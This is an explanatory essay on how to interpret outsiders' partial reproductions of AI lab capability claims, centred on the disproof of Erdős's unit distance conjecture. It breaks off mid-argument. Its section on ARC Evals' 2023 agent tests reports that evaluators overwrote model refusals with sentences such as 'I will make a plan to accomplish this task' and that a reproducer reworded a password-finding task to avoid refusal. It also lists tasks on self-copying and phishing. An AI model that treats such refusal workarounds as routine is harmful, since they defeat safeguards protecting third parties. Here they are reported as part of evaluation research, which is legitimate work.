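# What it shows when outsiders partly reproduce an AI laboratory's result with a publicly released model

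## What a capability claim contains and what counts as reproducing it

AI laboratories often introduce a new model by announcing something no earlier model had done, such as proving an open conjecture, finding a serious flaw in widely used software, or setting a record on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems with a rule for marking the answers). In many cases nobody outside the laboratory can use the model yet. Within days, someone gives the same problem to a model already on the market and gets all or much of the result. Some people conclude that the laboratory overstated its model's lead. Others reply that the outsider had help that the laboratory's model didn't have, or that the problem was never as hard as it looked. For example, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in plane geometry, and outsiders obtained a version of the disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro.

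A *capability claim* is a laboratory's statement that a given model did a given task under given conditions. While outsiders cannot run that model, it is a *withheld model*. A *public model* is one that anyone can download or use through an interface its maker operates. A *partial reproduction* achieves only part of the announced result, or uses help that the original run did not have.

### The four parts of a claim

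A capability claim has four parts: the result is correct (correctness), the named model produced it in the way the laboratory described (attribution), earlier models could not have produced it (novelty), and it was hard to get (difficulty).

Outsiders can often check correctness without access to the model. Mathematicians can read a proof, and a computer can check every step if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language designed for this. Security engineers can try to trigger a reported software flaw. These checks catch false positives, meaning reports of a flaw or a proof where there is none. Attribution is much harder to check from outside because the evidence is in the laboratory's records of the run. Anyone with a public model and some time can test novelty. Difficulty depends on who or what is attempting the problem, since a problem can be hard for people and easy for machines,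 or the reverse.

An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Suppose a laboratory announces that its unreleased model, Alder, has proved a thirty-year-old conjecture from a one-sentence prompt.

- Only correctness holds if the proof is valid, but a staff mathematician supplied the decisive step, last year's public model writes the same proof on request, and the conjecture had stayed open because hardly anyone had looked at it.
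- Only attribution holds if Alder did write the proof alone from one sentence, but the proof has a gap, last year's model finds a valid one, and so does a student in an afternoon.
- Only novelty holds if the problem depends on a diagram that no earlier model could read. Any specialist can solve it at sight, Alder's proof is wrong, and staff wrote most of it.
- Only difficulty holds if specialists had tried for thirty years and failed. Alder's proof is wrong and staff wrote most of it, while last year's model reaches a valid proof after ten thousand runs.

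If an outsider gets the proof from last year's model without giving it any help, that refutes the claim that the capability is new, but it isn't evidence about whether Alder worked alone.

### What surrounds the model

The phrase "in the way described" covers more than the model. A language model takes in text and writes text, usually with some randomness, so two runs on the same prompt can end differently. For long tasks, engineers put the model inside a *scaffold*, a program that prompts it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a command line, checks its output and passes results on. A scaffold used in a test is called a harness. The choice of scaffold can change the outcome considerably. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI systems redo the statistics of 48 social-science papers, and GPT-5.4 did better on a scaffold called OpenCode than on two others.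 They found that it did better because it used much more text, which also made the runs longer and more expensive.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, a better scaffold or more attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites earlier research in which single elicitation techniques raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. This makes it harder to claim that a capability is new, since an older model with good elicitation may match a newer one with little.

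The *attempt budget* is the number of runs, the time or the money that someone spends before succeeding or giving up. Whether it is large enough depends on the *success rate per attempt*, the chance that one run under fixed conditions succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a hundred runs will probably look incapable after five runs and capable after five hundred.

A *hint* is information that the outsider's model receives and the original run did not have, such as the name of a useful theorem or the file that contains the flaw. The fact that a solution exists is also a hint, and every outsider has it after an announcement. Even an outsider who keeps it out of the prompt knows that it is worth trying again after a failure, and whether the answer is yes or no.

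*Contamination* means that the answer, or much of it, reaches the model through its training data or through a search. Kohler and colleagues found in early versions of their set-up that systems with access to a paper's results often just copied them. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built *PaperBench*, a test in which AI systems rebuild published machine-learning research from scratch. To guard against systems using the original code from the web, they listed forbidden sites for each paper, searched the logs for visits, and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. A public model with a search tool can also find a laboratory's proof once it has been published.

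### Re-running, re-implementation and replication

Researchers have several names for repeating a study and do not agree on what they mean. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a review of 34 definitions that found no common one, and describe two schools that swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". If a team writes its own code from a paper's description and runs it on the paper's data, Desai and colleagues call this independent reproducibility. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, call it replicability because the code is different. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the NeurIPS conference, calls it robustness.

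The most convenient division for present purposes comes from economics. Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, distinguish studies by what they keep from the original, and Kohler and colleagues build on their scheme. In plain terms:

- Re-running means applying the original code to the original data.
- Re-implementation means redoing the analysis on the same data from the written description, without the original code.
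- Replication means testing the same claim on new data.

For a capability claim, re-running would mean giving the same version of the model the same problem again, with the same prompt and scaffold. Re-implementation would keep the model and the problem but rebuild the scaffold from the laboratory's account. Replication would test the model on new problems of the same kind. All three keep the same model because the claim is about that model. An outsider who substitutes a public model has therefore done none of them in the strict sense.

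Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, propose a looser definition and reject the idea that replication means repeating a procedure. On their account, a study is a replication if a result that agrees with the earlier claim would raise confidence in it and a result that disagrees would lower it. If only agreement would affect confidence, the study tests how far the finding generalises. A public model's failure would not lower confidence in the attribution part of the claim, since the laboratory had said all along that earlier models could not do the task. So by this standard too, the outsider has not replicated the withheld model's performance. The outsider's experiment does properly test the novelty part, because a public model's success counts against novelty and repeated failure under good elicitation counts somewhat in its favour.

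A reproduction can safely use a different model when the model is only an instrument. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reanalyse published studies, then repeated the work with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1. The three models' conclusions matched the original ones in 80, 81 and 83% of studies. This agreement strengthened the claim because it was about language models in general. Another model's success does not provide the same support for a laboratory's claim about one specific model.

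In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the code to run them, from closed models, which outsiders reach only through an interface. They argue that a closed model is good enough for showing that something is possible, or for producing a solution that people can then verify. It is not good enough for comparing two models, because the maker may change it without notice and users cannot separate the model from the hidden instructions, filters and search tools around it. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. One verified success with a public model can therefore establish that a public system can reach the result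 without showing how it compares with the withheld model.

Strict re-running may also be possible only for a short time. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it measured between 30 May and 11 June 2026 were no longer available by 17 August. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) recommends including open models in a study because providers withdraw them less often.

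### What a laboratory would have to disclose

Repeating a result fairly, or even making a fair comparison with it, requires eight pieces of information. The table lists each one and the facts that leaving it out can hide.

| Item | What to state | What an omission can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether customers will get the same one | A stronger internal version |
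| Prompt | The full text, including every follow-up message | Hints from staff, such as the right method |
| Scaffold | The program around the model and its settings | Progress that came from checking and retrying more than from the model |
| Tools | Search, code execution, proof checkers | An answer, or a close relative of it, that came from the web |
| Attempts | The number of runs and how many succeeded | A very low success rate per attempt |
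| Problems tried | Every problem, including the failures | One success picked from hundreds of problems |
| Human selection | Who read the outputs, and how they chose or edited | Expert labour in discarding wrong answers |
| Cost | Money, computing time and length of output | Spending that might have taken an older model just as far |

Readers easily confuse the number of attempts at a problem with the number of problems tried. A laboratory may report a single proof after running its model two hundred times on one conjecture, or once on each of two hundred conjectures. The first shows success through repeated attempts at a chosen problem, while the second shows a low success rate across many problems, and an outsider repeating the work needs to know which was done. McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to report selection methods such as "best-of-N", in which the model writes N answers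 and only the best one counts. Selection adds no human insight if a program such as Lean picks out the valid answer, but if a specialist picks it, the specialist's judgement contributed to the result.

Several proposals now call for much of this. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model version, its configuration and the date of the run as necessary for any verification. The template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to state whether the results came from a version other than the released one, and whether they left earlier runs unreported. Actual reporting has been less consistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and listed detailed documentation of elicitation among the industry's weak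 points.

Some omissions are justified because a full account of a dangerous test can help people misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show these details to an independent body and publish that body's statement. They also concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders replicate a result that depends on a private model or scaffold.

### An early case: the ARC Evals agents of 2023

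Outsiders were repeating capability tests before the current disputes. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI systems could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. They worked at ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models and is now called METR. They built four agents, each a language model in a scaffold that let it act on a computer, and gave each agent twelve tasks. Three agents used versions of GPT-4, including a pre-release version, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals described the scaffolds but did not publish their code.

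A programmer then wrote a GPT-4 agent modelled on the simplest of the four and published the results as *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*. This was close to a re-implementation, with some changes. The agent ran on a laptop instead of a cloud server. It had accounts for Amazon's cloud service and the telephone service Twilio, but no email address or debit card, and no login for several websites.

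The agent completed five tasks: finding a password in a file system, listing the BBC's most-read articles, looking up a figure on Wikipedia, creating a Bitcoin wallet and making a phone call. The ARC Evals agents had completed all of these except the wallet. The agent partly succeeded at counting the dogs in a picture. It called an image-recognition service correctly but misread the reply and reported one dog instead of three. It failed to find a company's new employees and their email addresses, to install a language model on a rented server, and to write a working agent. One of ARC Evals' agents had got further on the server task. The programmer did not attempt the remaining three tasks, which were a script to restart the agent automatically, a phishing attack and an increase in the amount of text a model can handle.

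ARC Evals and the programmer both had to get round refusals. When a model declined a task, ARC Evals' overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let it continue. The programmer reworded the password task to ask for "information" about an email address. Neither change supplied the answer, but a reader who saw only the scores would not know that people had stepped in. In the comments on *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, the programmer reported spending two to three hours improving the prompt, with one template for all tasks. A commenter objected that results of this kind depend heavily on the skill of whoever writes the prompt.

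The programmer wrote that neither set of results put an upper bound on the risk from any model, and Kinniment and colleagues had said the same of theirs. Each test measured one agent. A better prompt or scaffold, or further training on examples of completed tasks, could let the same model complete tasks it had failed, as had already happened with the Bitcoin wallet. The same caution applies to claims of novelty. When a public model fails at a task, it has failed only with that scaffold and that number of attempts, and someone else may still get the result from it.

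## The unit distance conjecture: OpenAI's disproof and the version obtained from GPT-5.5 Pro

The unit distance problem, posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős in 1946, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives an example with nine dots. In a row, each an inch from the next, they contain eight pairs that are exactly an inch apart, but in a three-by-three grid with the same spacing they contain twelve.

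Erdős showed that a square grid of n points with carefully chosen spacing has about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, where C is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra exponent shrinks towards zero and the count grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that n points have at most n^(1+o(1)) unit distances, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved the best known upper bound, of order n^(4/3), in 1984. Disproving the conjecture required a fixed number δ above zero, however small, and arrangements of ever more points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

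In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and he later raised the prize to $500. On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, put it on a list of the ten best Erdős problems. He wrote the list partly because AI systems had solved several much easier Erdős problems and some people had concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

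### From the square grid to larger number fields

Erdős's grid has many unit distances because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. The Understanding AI article *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives two examples. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 equals 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². If they are 1/√65 apart, each such point has 16, because 65 equals 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

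These numbers can be explained with the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one marks a point of the grid. The sum a² + b² factors into (a + bi)(a − bi), and every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 factors in the same way. For example, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one of the factors of 5 by one of the factors of 13 gives a Gaussian integer a + bi with a² + b² = 65. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter-turns gives 16 points in total. For a product of t different primes of this kind, the count is 4 × 2^t.

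Each extra prime therefore doubles the number of unit neighbours. But the primes keep getting larger, and the grid must be wide enough to hold steps whose length is the square root of their product. A grid of n points has room for only about log n / log log n primes, which gives Erdős's slowly shrinking exponent.

OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the paper OpenAI published with the proof, gives the following argument.

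1. **Choose the fields.** A number field is a system of numbers made by adding solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. One example is all numbers a + b√2 with a and b fractions. Its degree is 2, because it takes two fractions to specify a member. The proof uses an endless sequence of fields that contain i and have degree 2f, with f growing without limit.
2. **Split the same primes further.** In the Gaussian integers a suitable prime gives one pair of factors. In these fields it gives f pairs. A fixed set of t primes then offers 2^(tf) choices of factors, and none of the primes has become any larger.
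3. **Turn the choices into steps of length 1.** Dividing 2 + i by its mirror image 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1. The proof does the same in the larger fields, where there is a complication: a choice of factors need not correspond to an actual number. The choices fall into classes, and only the quotient of two choices from the same class is sure to be a number. The proof therefore needs fields with few classes, at most H^f for some fixed H, and enough primes that 2^t exceeds H. Some class then contains a number of choices that grows exponentially with f, and each of them yields a different unit step.
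4. **Build a grid in many dimensions.** Just as a + b√2 has a twin, a − b√2, each number in these fields has f versions in the complex plane. Taken together as coordinates, they place the field's whole numbers on a regular lattice in 2f dimensions. The steps from the third stage have length 1 in every coordinate at once. The proof cuts out the part of a shifted lattice in which every coordinate lies in a disc of fixed radius, wide enough that the steps lost at the edges do not cancel the gain.
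5. **Project onto the plane.** Keep the first coordinate of each point and discard the others. No two points land on the same spot, because their difference would be a number other than zero with a version equal to zero, and there is none. Each step had length 1 in the first coordinate, so it is now a unit distance in the plane.
6. **Compare the growth rates.** The number of points n is at most e^(Bf), and the average point has at least e^(γf/2) unit neighbours, where B and γ are fixed positive numbers. The number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of n. The proof takes δ = γ/4B.

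Number theorists already knew how to construct suitable fields. The method goes back to work by Golod and Shafarevich in the 1960s, and Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire later developed it. The growing degree of the fields is a new ingredient, according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that nine outside mathematicians wrote at the time of the announcement.

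The model's proof shows only that some δ exists. The first published value, about 6.24 × 10^-38, comes from the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, though it is often attributed to the model, as in the Mathematical Association of America column *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*. Alon and colleagues worked out one example, using the smallest setting that cleared the required threshold, so the value is a poor guide to how far the method can go. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton and one of the nine, soon showed that δ can be 0.014. With his value, n^δ reaches 2 at roughly 3 × 10^21 points, whereas with the first value n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits. The true exponent is still known only to lie between 1.014 and 4/3.

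### What OpenAI disclosed on 20 May 2026

OpenAI (2026) described the model as a new general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, put it in a scaffold that searched through proof strategies, or directed it at this problem in particular. The proof came from an evaluation on "a collection of Erdős problems".

OpenAI also published the full text of the prompt and the model's answer. An AI system had written the prompt, which asked for a proof or disproof of the sharper form of the conjecture, with C/log log n in the exponent. The prompt favoured neither outcome and specified that partial progress would not count. A disproof of the sharper form would not necessarily have disproved the n^(1+o(1)) version, but the model's construction disproves both. An automated grading system rated the answer very likely correct before people at OpenAI started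 to study it. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Sellke and Sawhney then asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check it, and he was soon convinced. Other outside number theorists also confirmed it.

There is little doubt that the result is correct. Its attribution to the model is better documented than usual, since anyone can read the prompt and see that it contains no mathematical hint. But the attribution still depends on OpenAI's word that the prompt was the whole input, and OpenAI did not state in its announcement whether the model could search the web or run code.

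OpenAI did not name the model or say how many problems were in the collection, how many of them the model solved, or how many attempts it made at this one before its first success. Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the proof "in one shot", meaning in a single answer without back-and-forth, but it could have failed any number of times before that. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, pointed out that the result also does not show how often an AI system has claimed a proof and been wrong. For this model, the missing figures would be the number of wrong proofs it claimed in the same evaluation and how many of those the automated grader accepted.

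OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing per attempt. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart shows the internal model succeeding about half the time with the most computing. At that rate, a laboratory needs two attempts on average, so the proof was not one lucky answer among thousands, at least with that much computing. The success may still have been selected from attempts at many problems, since the chart would look the same if the model had failed on hundreds of other Erdős problems.

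The model's answer fills about three pages. The 125 pages mentioned in some accounts are OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, not the proof. This document is a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards its answer. The raw text is still private. In the opening pages of the summary, the model looks for loopholes in the wording, tries several known methods for proving the conjecture, and tests constructions that turn out weaker than Erdős's grid. It repeatedly returns to the grid as the benchmark before turning to number fields. Because the summary is rewritten, it is weak evidence of the exact order of events or of how much work went into each idea.

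### Xiao Ma's session with GPT-5.5 Pro

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got a disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, then the strongest publicly available version of ChatGPT. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who wrote the companion paper with eight others, shared the news. The fullest account is *But Dumbo could already fly?* in The Intrinsic Perspective, in which the writer Erik Hoel describes Ma's transcript.

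According to Hoel, Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them. Hoel calls the outcome "the exact same result" and considers Ma's help minimal. Understanding AI likewise describes the help as a small hint.

Both accounts omit how many sessions Ma tried, whether web search was on, and who, if anyone, checked the output. Each of these details could change what the result means.

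Hoel read the transcript of the exchange that worked, which would look the same whether Ma succeeded on the first try or the fortieth. GPT-5.5 Pro probably has a fair success rate with these hints if Ma needed only one try, but the rate may be a few per cent if he needed forty.

The search setting matters because OpenAI's proof was already on the web. GPT-5.5 Pro is very unlikely to have learned the proof in its original training, because people were using the model before OpenAI announced the proof. Noga Alon mentions in the companion paper that he briefly tried the model. But with search on, the model could have found the proof or a news report that mentioned algebraic number theory, and a reader would need the session log to rule this out.

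The lack of a named checker is less worrying than it would be for an unsolved problem, because anyone with the right training can now compare the output with a verified proof. But "the same result" could mean a complete argument or only the same main idea, and the difference is large here. In the companion paper, Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, lists decisions that remain even after someone has decided to use number fields: how large the primes and the region should be, and how much splitting to require. He found the construction intimidating even for a person who knows how it works.

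Ma also chose which idea the model should develop. Hoel mentions this as one of the prompts, but it may have been the most valuable help in the session. Ma is a mathematician who has made progress on Hilbert's sixth problem, and he chose after OpenAI had announced that the answer came from number theory. If the model offered five ideas and he picked the one about number fields, he made a judgement that OpenAI's model had to make alone. Hoel replies that a program could pursue every idea in turn. That would take about five times as much computation in this example, and something would still have to distinguish the one valid proof from four plausible failures. OpenAI used an automated grader for that.

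### Why "it is false" is a large hint

In the companion paper, Gowers argues that a yes-or-no answer was worth more than one bit as a hint in this case. He and his research group have discussed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert could replace a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers suggests a measure such as 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof. His first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. Someone could encode that as a single bit, with 0 for "disprove" and 1 for "prove", but Gowers thinks it should count for more because it was so surprising. He had thought a little about the problem himself, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

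Information theory offers a way to put numbers on this. Learning something that one had thought had probability p conveys log2(1/p) bits. If experts gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, "it is false" carries about 4.3 bits and "it is true" would have carried less than 0.1. The practical effect is easier to see in terms of time. Someone who divides their effort according to those odds spends one hour in twenty looking for counterexamples. After the hint they spend all twenty. (The 5% is only an illustration, and Gowers gives no figure.)

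The second half of Ma's hint, that the disproof was already known, separately gives the solver a reason to keep searching, because a counterexample must exist. Tsimerman had tried to build one from number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but that kind of argument takes a lot of time and often fails. Sawin explains why there was so little encouragement along the way. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid takes one larger field and lets the region of points grow, and it gives exactly Erdős's bound, whichever field one picks. That calculation gives no reason to expect that a sequence of fields would do better.

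Bloom lists four conditions a mathematician had to meet to find the proof: spend serious time on the problem, seriously try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (the branch of number theory that supplies the fields) to finish. Ma's prompts met the first two, and his choice of idea may have helped with the third. The session most strongly supports the claim that GPT-5.5 Pro had the technical knowledge and could apply it to a problem from a different area.

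Wood makes a similar point about people. She believes that if the experts behind the companion paper had gathered a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and spent as much time on it as they later spent on the AI's proof, they would have found one. But without the AI's proof, nobody had a reason to assemble them. She thinks the difficulty was mostly in knowing that the search was worthwhile. The columnist at MAA largely agrees, and credits the AI with working on the hypothesis that Erdős was wrong and putting in the effort. Tsimerman tried the right direction and still failed, so choosing it was not enough for everyone.

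A hint that would help a mathematician a lot may help a language model less. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that most of the internal model's reasoning went into building counterexamples, although the prompt was neutral and the literature favoured the conjecture. He suggests that this came from good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, or a general tendency to attempt constructions. If GPT-5.5 Pro has the same tendency, Ma's hint did little more than save it some work. If it usually defers to the majority view, it might not have found the disproof without the hint. Running OpenAI's published prompt on GPT-5.5 Pro, with no hint and with search off, would show which is true. Neither Hoel nor Understanding AI reports such a run.

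### Hoel's demand for controls and Brown's reply

Hoel accepts that the disproof is historic but objects to a conclusion he thinks the announcement invites, that the new model is a step up in ability. He argues that OpenAI would need controls to show this, meaning failed attempts by earlier models. Without them, the success might have come from trying many open problems until one was solved, from some peculiarity that made this problem easy, or from better elicitation. He takes Ma's session as a sign that the gap between the models is small. He compares the hint that the problem had been solved to the magic feather that Disney's Dumbo thinks he needs to fly. On his sceptical reading, the new model's only demonstrated advantage is that it doesn't need the hint. He then asks about GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3, and says no one knows which version would have been too weak.

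According to Hoel's paraphrase, Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model shifts the intelligence curve and makes such discoveries easier.

Hoel is right about what a claim of progress requires, but OpenAI's written claim was narrower than the one he attacks. The company called the proof the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. That claim is about what had happened, so Ma's session doesn't refute it. GPT-5.5 Pro may have been able to disprove the conjecture in April, but nobody had got it to do so. Many readers inferred that earlier models could not have done it, and that inference does need the evidence Hoel asks for.

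Ma's session changed both the model and the prompt, so it is not the control either. The two models, each with and without the hints, make four combinations. OpenAI's chart shows a success rate of about one half for the internal model without hints at the largest budget. GPT-5.5 Pro with hints has one success from an unknown number of attempts. The combination that matters most for Hoel's argument is GPT-5.5 Pro without hints, and his essay contains no result for it.

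Of his three alternative explanations, the search across problems has the most support. OpenAI says it tried the model on a collection of problems, and Litt observes in the companion paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from working through lists of problems and solving some of them. It is also plausible that the problem was unusually suitable. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he thought a proof would probably have required a major new idea, while he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things. Elicitation by OpenAI has less support, because the prompt is public and plain. With a success rate near one half, the company did not need to search long for the right wording, though Hoel wonders whether it rewrote the prompt a million times.

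Brown's reply is compatible with Ma's result, since a model can make a discovery easier without being the first that could make it. Suppose a laboratory tries 300 open problems, three of which are within reach of current methods. A model that solves those three half the time needs two attempts per problem, or 600 runs, for a 75% chance at each. A model that solves them once in a hundred attempts needs about 138 attempts per problem, or more than 41,000 runs, for the same chance, and someone or something has to reject all the wrong proofs. Both models "can" solve the three problems, but only the first would be likely to do so in an ordinary evaluation. Once the laboratory announces which problem it solved, an outsider with the weaker model can skip the other 299 and make all the attempts on that one.

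This also limits Hoel's suggestion that the hints could be automated. For each open problem, a program could tell a model first that a disproof is known, and then that a proof is known. These statements would often be false but might still work as prompts, at roughly twice the cost. However, Ma knew which problem was worth the trouble, that it made sense to continue after a failure, and roughly what a correct answer looks like, and the program could not supply that knowledge. A model told that a disproof exists may also write a convincing false one.

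But Brown's claim is quantitative, and his reply, as Hoel reports it, gives no figures. The claim would be true whether the new model doubled the success rate or multiplied it by a hundred, and those results would justify very different headlines. GPT-5.5 Pro's success rate on the same prompt with the same budgets could show which is closer to the truth, but Understanding AI quotes only the internal model's rate, from OpenAI's chart.

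Hoel also asks why many more mathematical problems aren't being solved if public models are so close. Some already had been. The Decoder's *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD level math research* quotes Terence Tao's judgement that GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously". Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that an American amateur, Liam Price, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of another Erdős problem, about a generalisation of prime numbers, and it produced a solution. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google said that its own system had solved nine open Erdős problems, two of which had stood for more than fifty years. Understanding AI ranks the unit distance problem above all of these. The GPT results show that public models could sometimes solve open problems without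 any hint, so the new model's ability was not entirely new, but they do not show that GPT-5.4 Pro could have solved the unit distance problem.

Outsiders could not settle the matter by testing OpenAI's model themselves, since Quanta Magazine (2026) still described it on 3 August as an internal model unavailable to the public. They can test older public models, but only for a limited time, because providers withdraw old models quickly. The training data of any model trained after 20 May 2026 may include the proof or one of the many articles explaining it, in which case success would prove very little. Answering Hoel's question about GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 therefore requires models from before that date.

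## The unit distance conjecture again: Claude Mythos and a weaker statement

Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees said that the company's Claude Mythos model could also solve the unit distance problem. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* quotes the engineer Sholto Douglas, who wrote on X that Mythos solves it with a "cute, simple proof". Because Mythos was not publicly available at the time, the claim is evidence about OpenAI's lead over a rival laboratory but adds nothing to Ma's evidence about what outsiders can get from a public model.

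The proof that Anthropic published also establishes less than OpenAI's, which nobody could guess from the headline.

### Two forms of the conjecture

Mathematicians state Erdős's conjecture in two ways. In both, the maximum number of unit distances among n points is n^(1+x), where x tends to zero as n grows, but the two forms differ in how fast x must shrink. In the *uniform-constant form*, x is at most C/log log n for a single constant C and all large enough n. Apart from the constant, this is the growth rate of Erdős's square grid. In the *n^(1+o(1)) form*, x only has to tend to zero, however slowly.

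The uniform-constant form is the stronger claim, so a weaker result is enough to refute it. A disproof has to show that for every constant C, there are arbitrarily large n for which some set of n points has more than n^(1+C/log log n) unit distances. Refuting the n^(1+o(1)) form requires n^(1+δ) unit distances for some fixed δ > 0, which is what OpenAI's model found.

A fixed gain in the exponent refutes both forms. With Sawin's value of δ = 0.014 and C = 1, 1/ln ln n falls below δ once ln ln n exceeds about 71.4, which happens when n has about 4.6 × 10^30 digits. Beyond that point, any set of n points with n^1.014 unit distances has more than n^(1+1/ln ln n). Every value of C has such a threshold, and for C = 10 it is about ln ln n = 714.

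The n^(1+o(1)) form does not imply the uniform-constant form. Suppose the maximum number of unit distances among n points were n^(1+1/√(ln ln n)). The uniform-constant form would be false, because for any constant C, 1/√(ln ln n) is larger than C/ln ln n once ln ln n exceeds C². But the n^(1+o(1)) form would be true, because 1/√(ln ln n) tends to zero.

Sources differ on which form Erdős proposed in 1946. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gives the uniform-constant form, while *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a web page that tracks the best bounds, gives the other form. A disproof of the uniform-constant form would have fully answered OpenAI's prompt, and the last few lines of the model's answer derive one from the fixed gain.

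### Two proofs of the weaker result

Anthropic's document, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, names neither an author nor a model. The Decoder reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, prepared a version, which is probably this one. The theorem is that for infinitely many n, some set of n points has at least n^(1 + c·log log log n/log log n) unit distances, where c is a positive constant. Because log log log n grows without limit, this eventually exceeds the bound for any C. The extra exponent still tends to zero, as the introduction acknowledges.

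The proof uses number fields of growing degree d, as OpenAI's does. It gets its unit steps from solutions of a² + b² = 4 among the whole numbers of the field, whereas OpenAI's model factored a fixed set of primes. Halving a and b gives a step of length 1. Ordinary whole numbers give only four solutions, such as a = 2 and b = 0, but the chosen fields have infinitely many, for much the same reason that x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many in ordinary whole numbers. The logarithm of the number of steps is at least a multiple of d log log d, and the logarithm of the number of points is about a multiple of d log d. Dividing the first by the second gives an extra exponent of order log log d/log d, which shrinks as d grows.

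The constants are very poor, and the document contains no attempt to improve them. In the final inequality c is 1/192, so the theorem's bound exceeds the bound for C = 1 only once ln ln ln n is greater than 192. A short closing section is meant to confirm that the exponent tends to 1, but its argument is invalid because it derives an upper bound from a lower bound. The theorem does not depend on that section, but the error suggests that nobody edited the text closely.

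L. Alpöge's disproof of the uniform-constant form is one page long and uses simpler fields. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, the page for a computer-checked version, outlines the argument:

1. Start with the fractions, add i, and then add the square roots of g primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. With the single prime 3, this gives all numbers a + bi + c√3 + di√3 with a, b, c and d fractions. In general the degree is 2^(g+1).
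2. Let m be the product of the first t primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. In the new field, each of these primes has at least 2^(g−1) pairs of mirror-image factors. Taking one factor from each pair gives at least 2^(t·2^(g−1)) ways to split m into a factor and its mirror image.
3. Sort these choices into classes, as in OpenAI's proof, and keep a large class. The result is a large set of numbers that all have the same length in any given coordinate. They serve as the steps.
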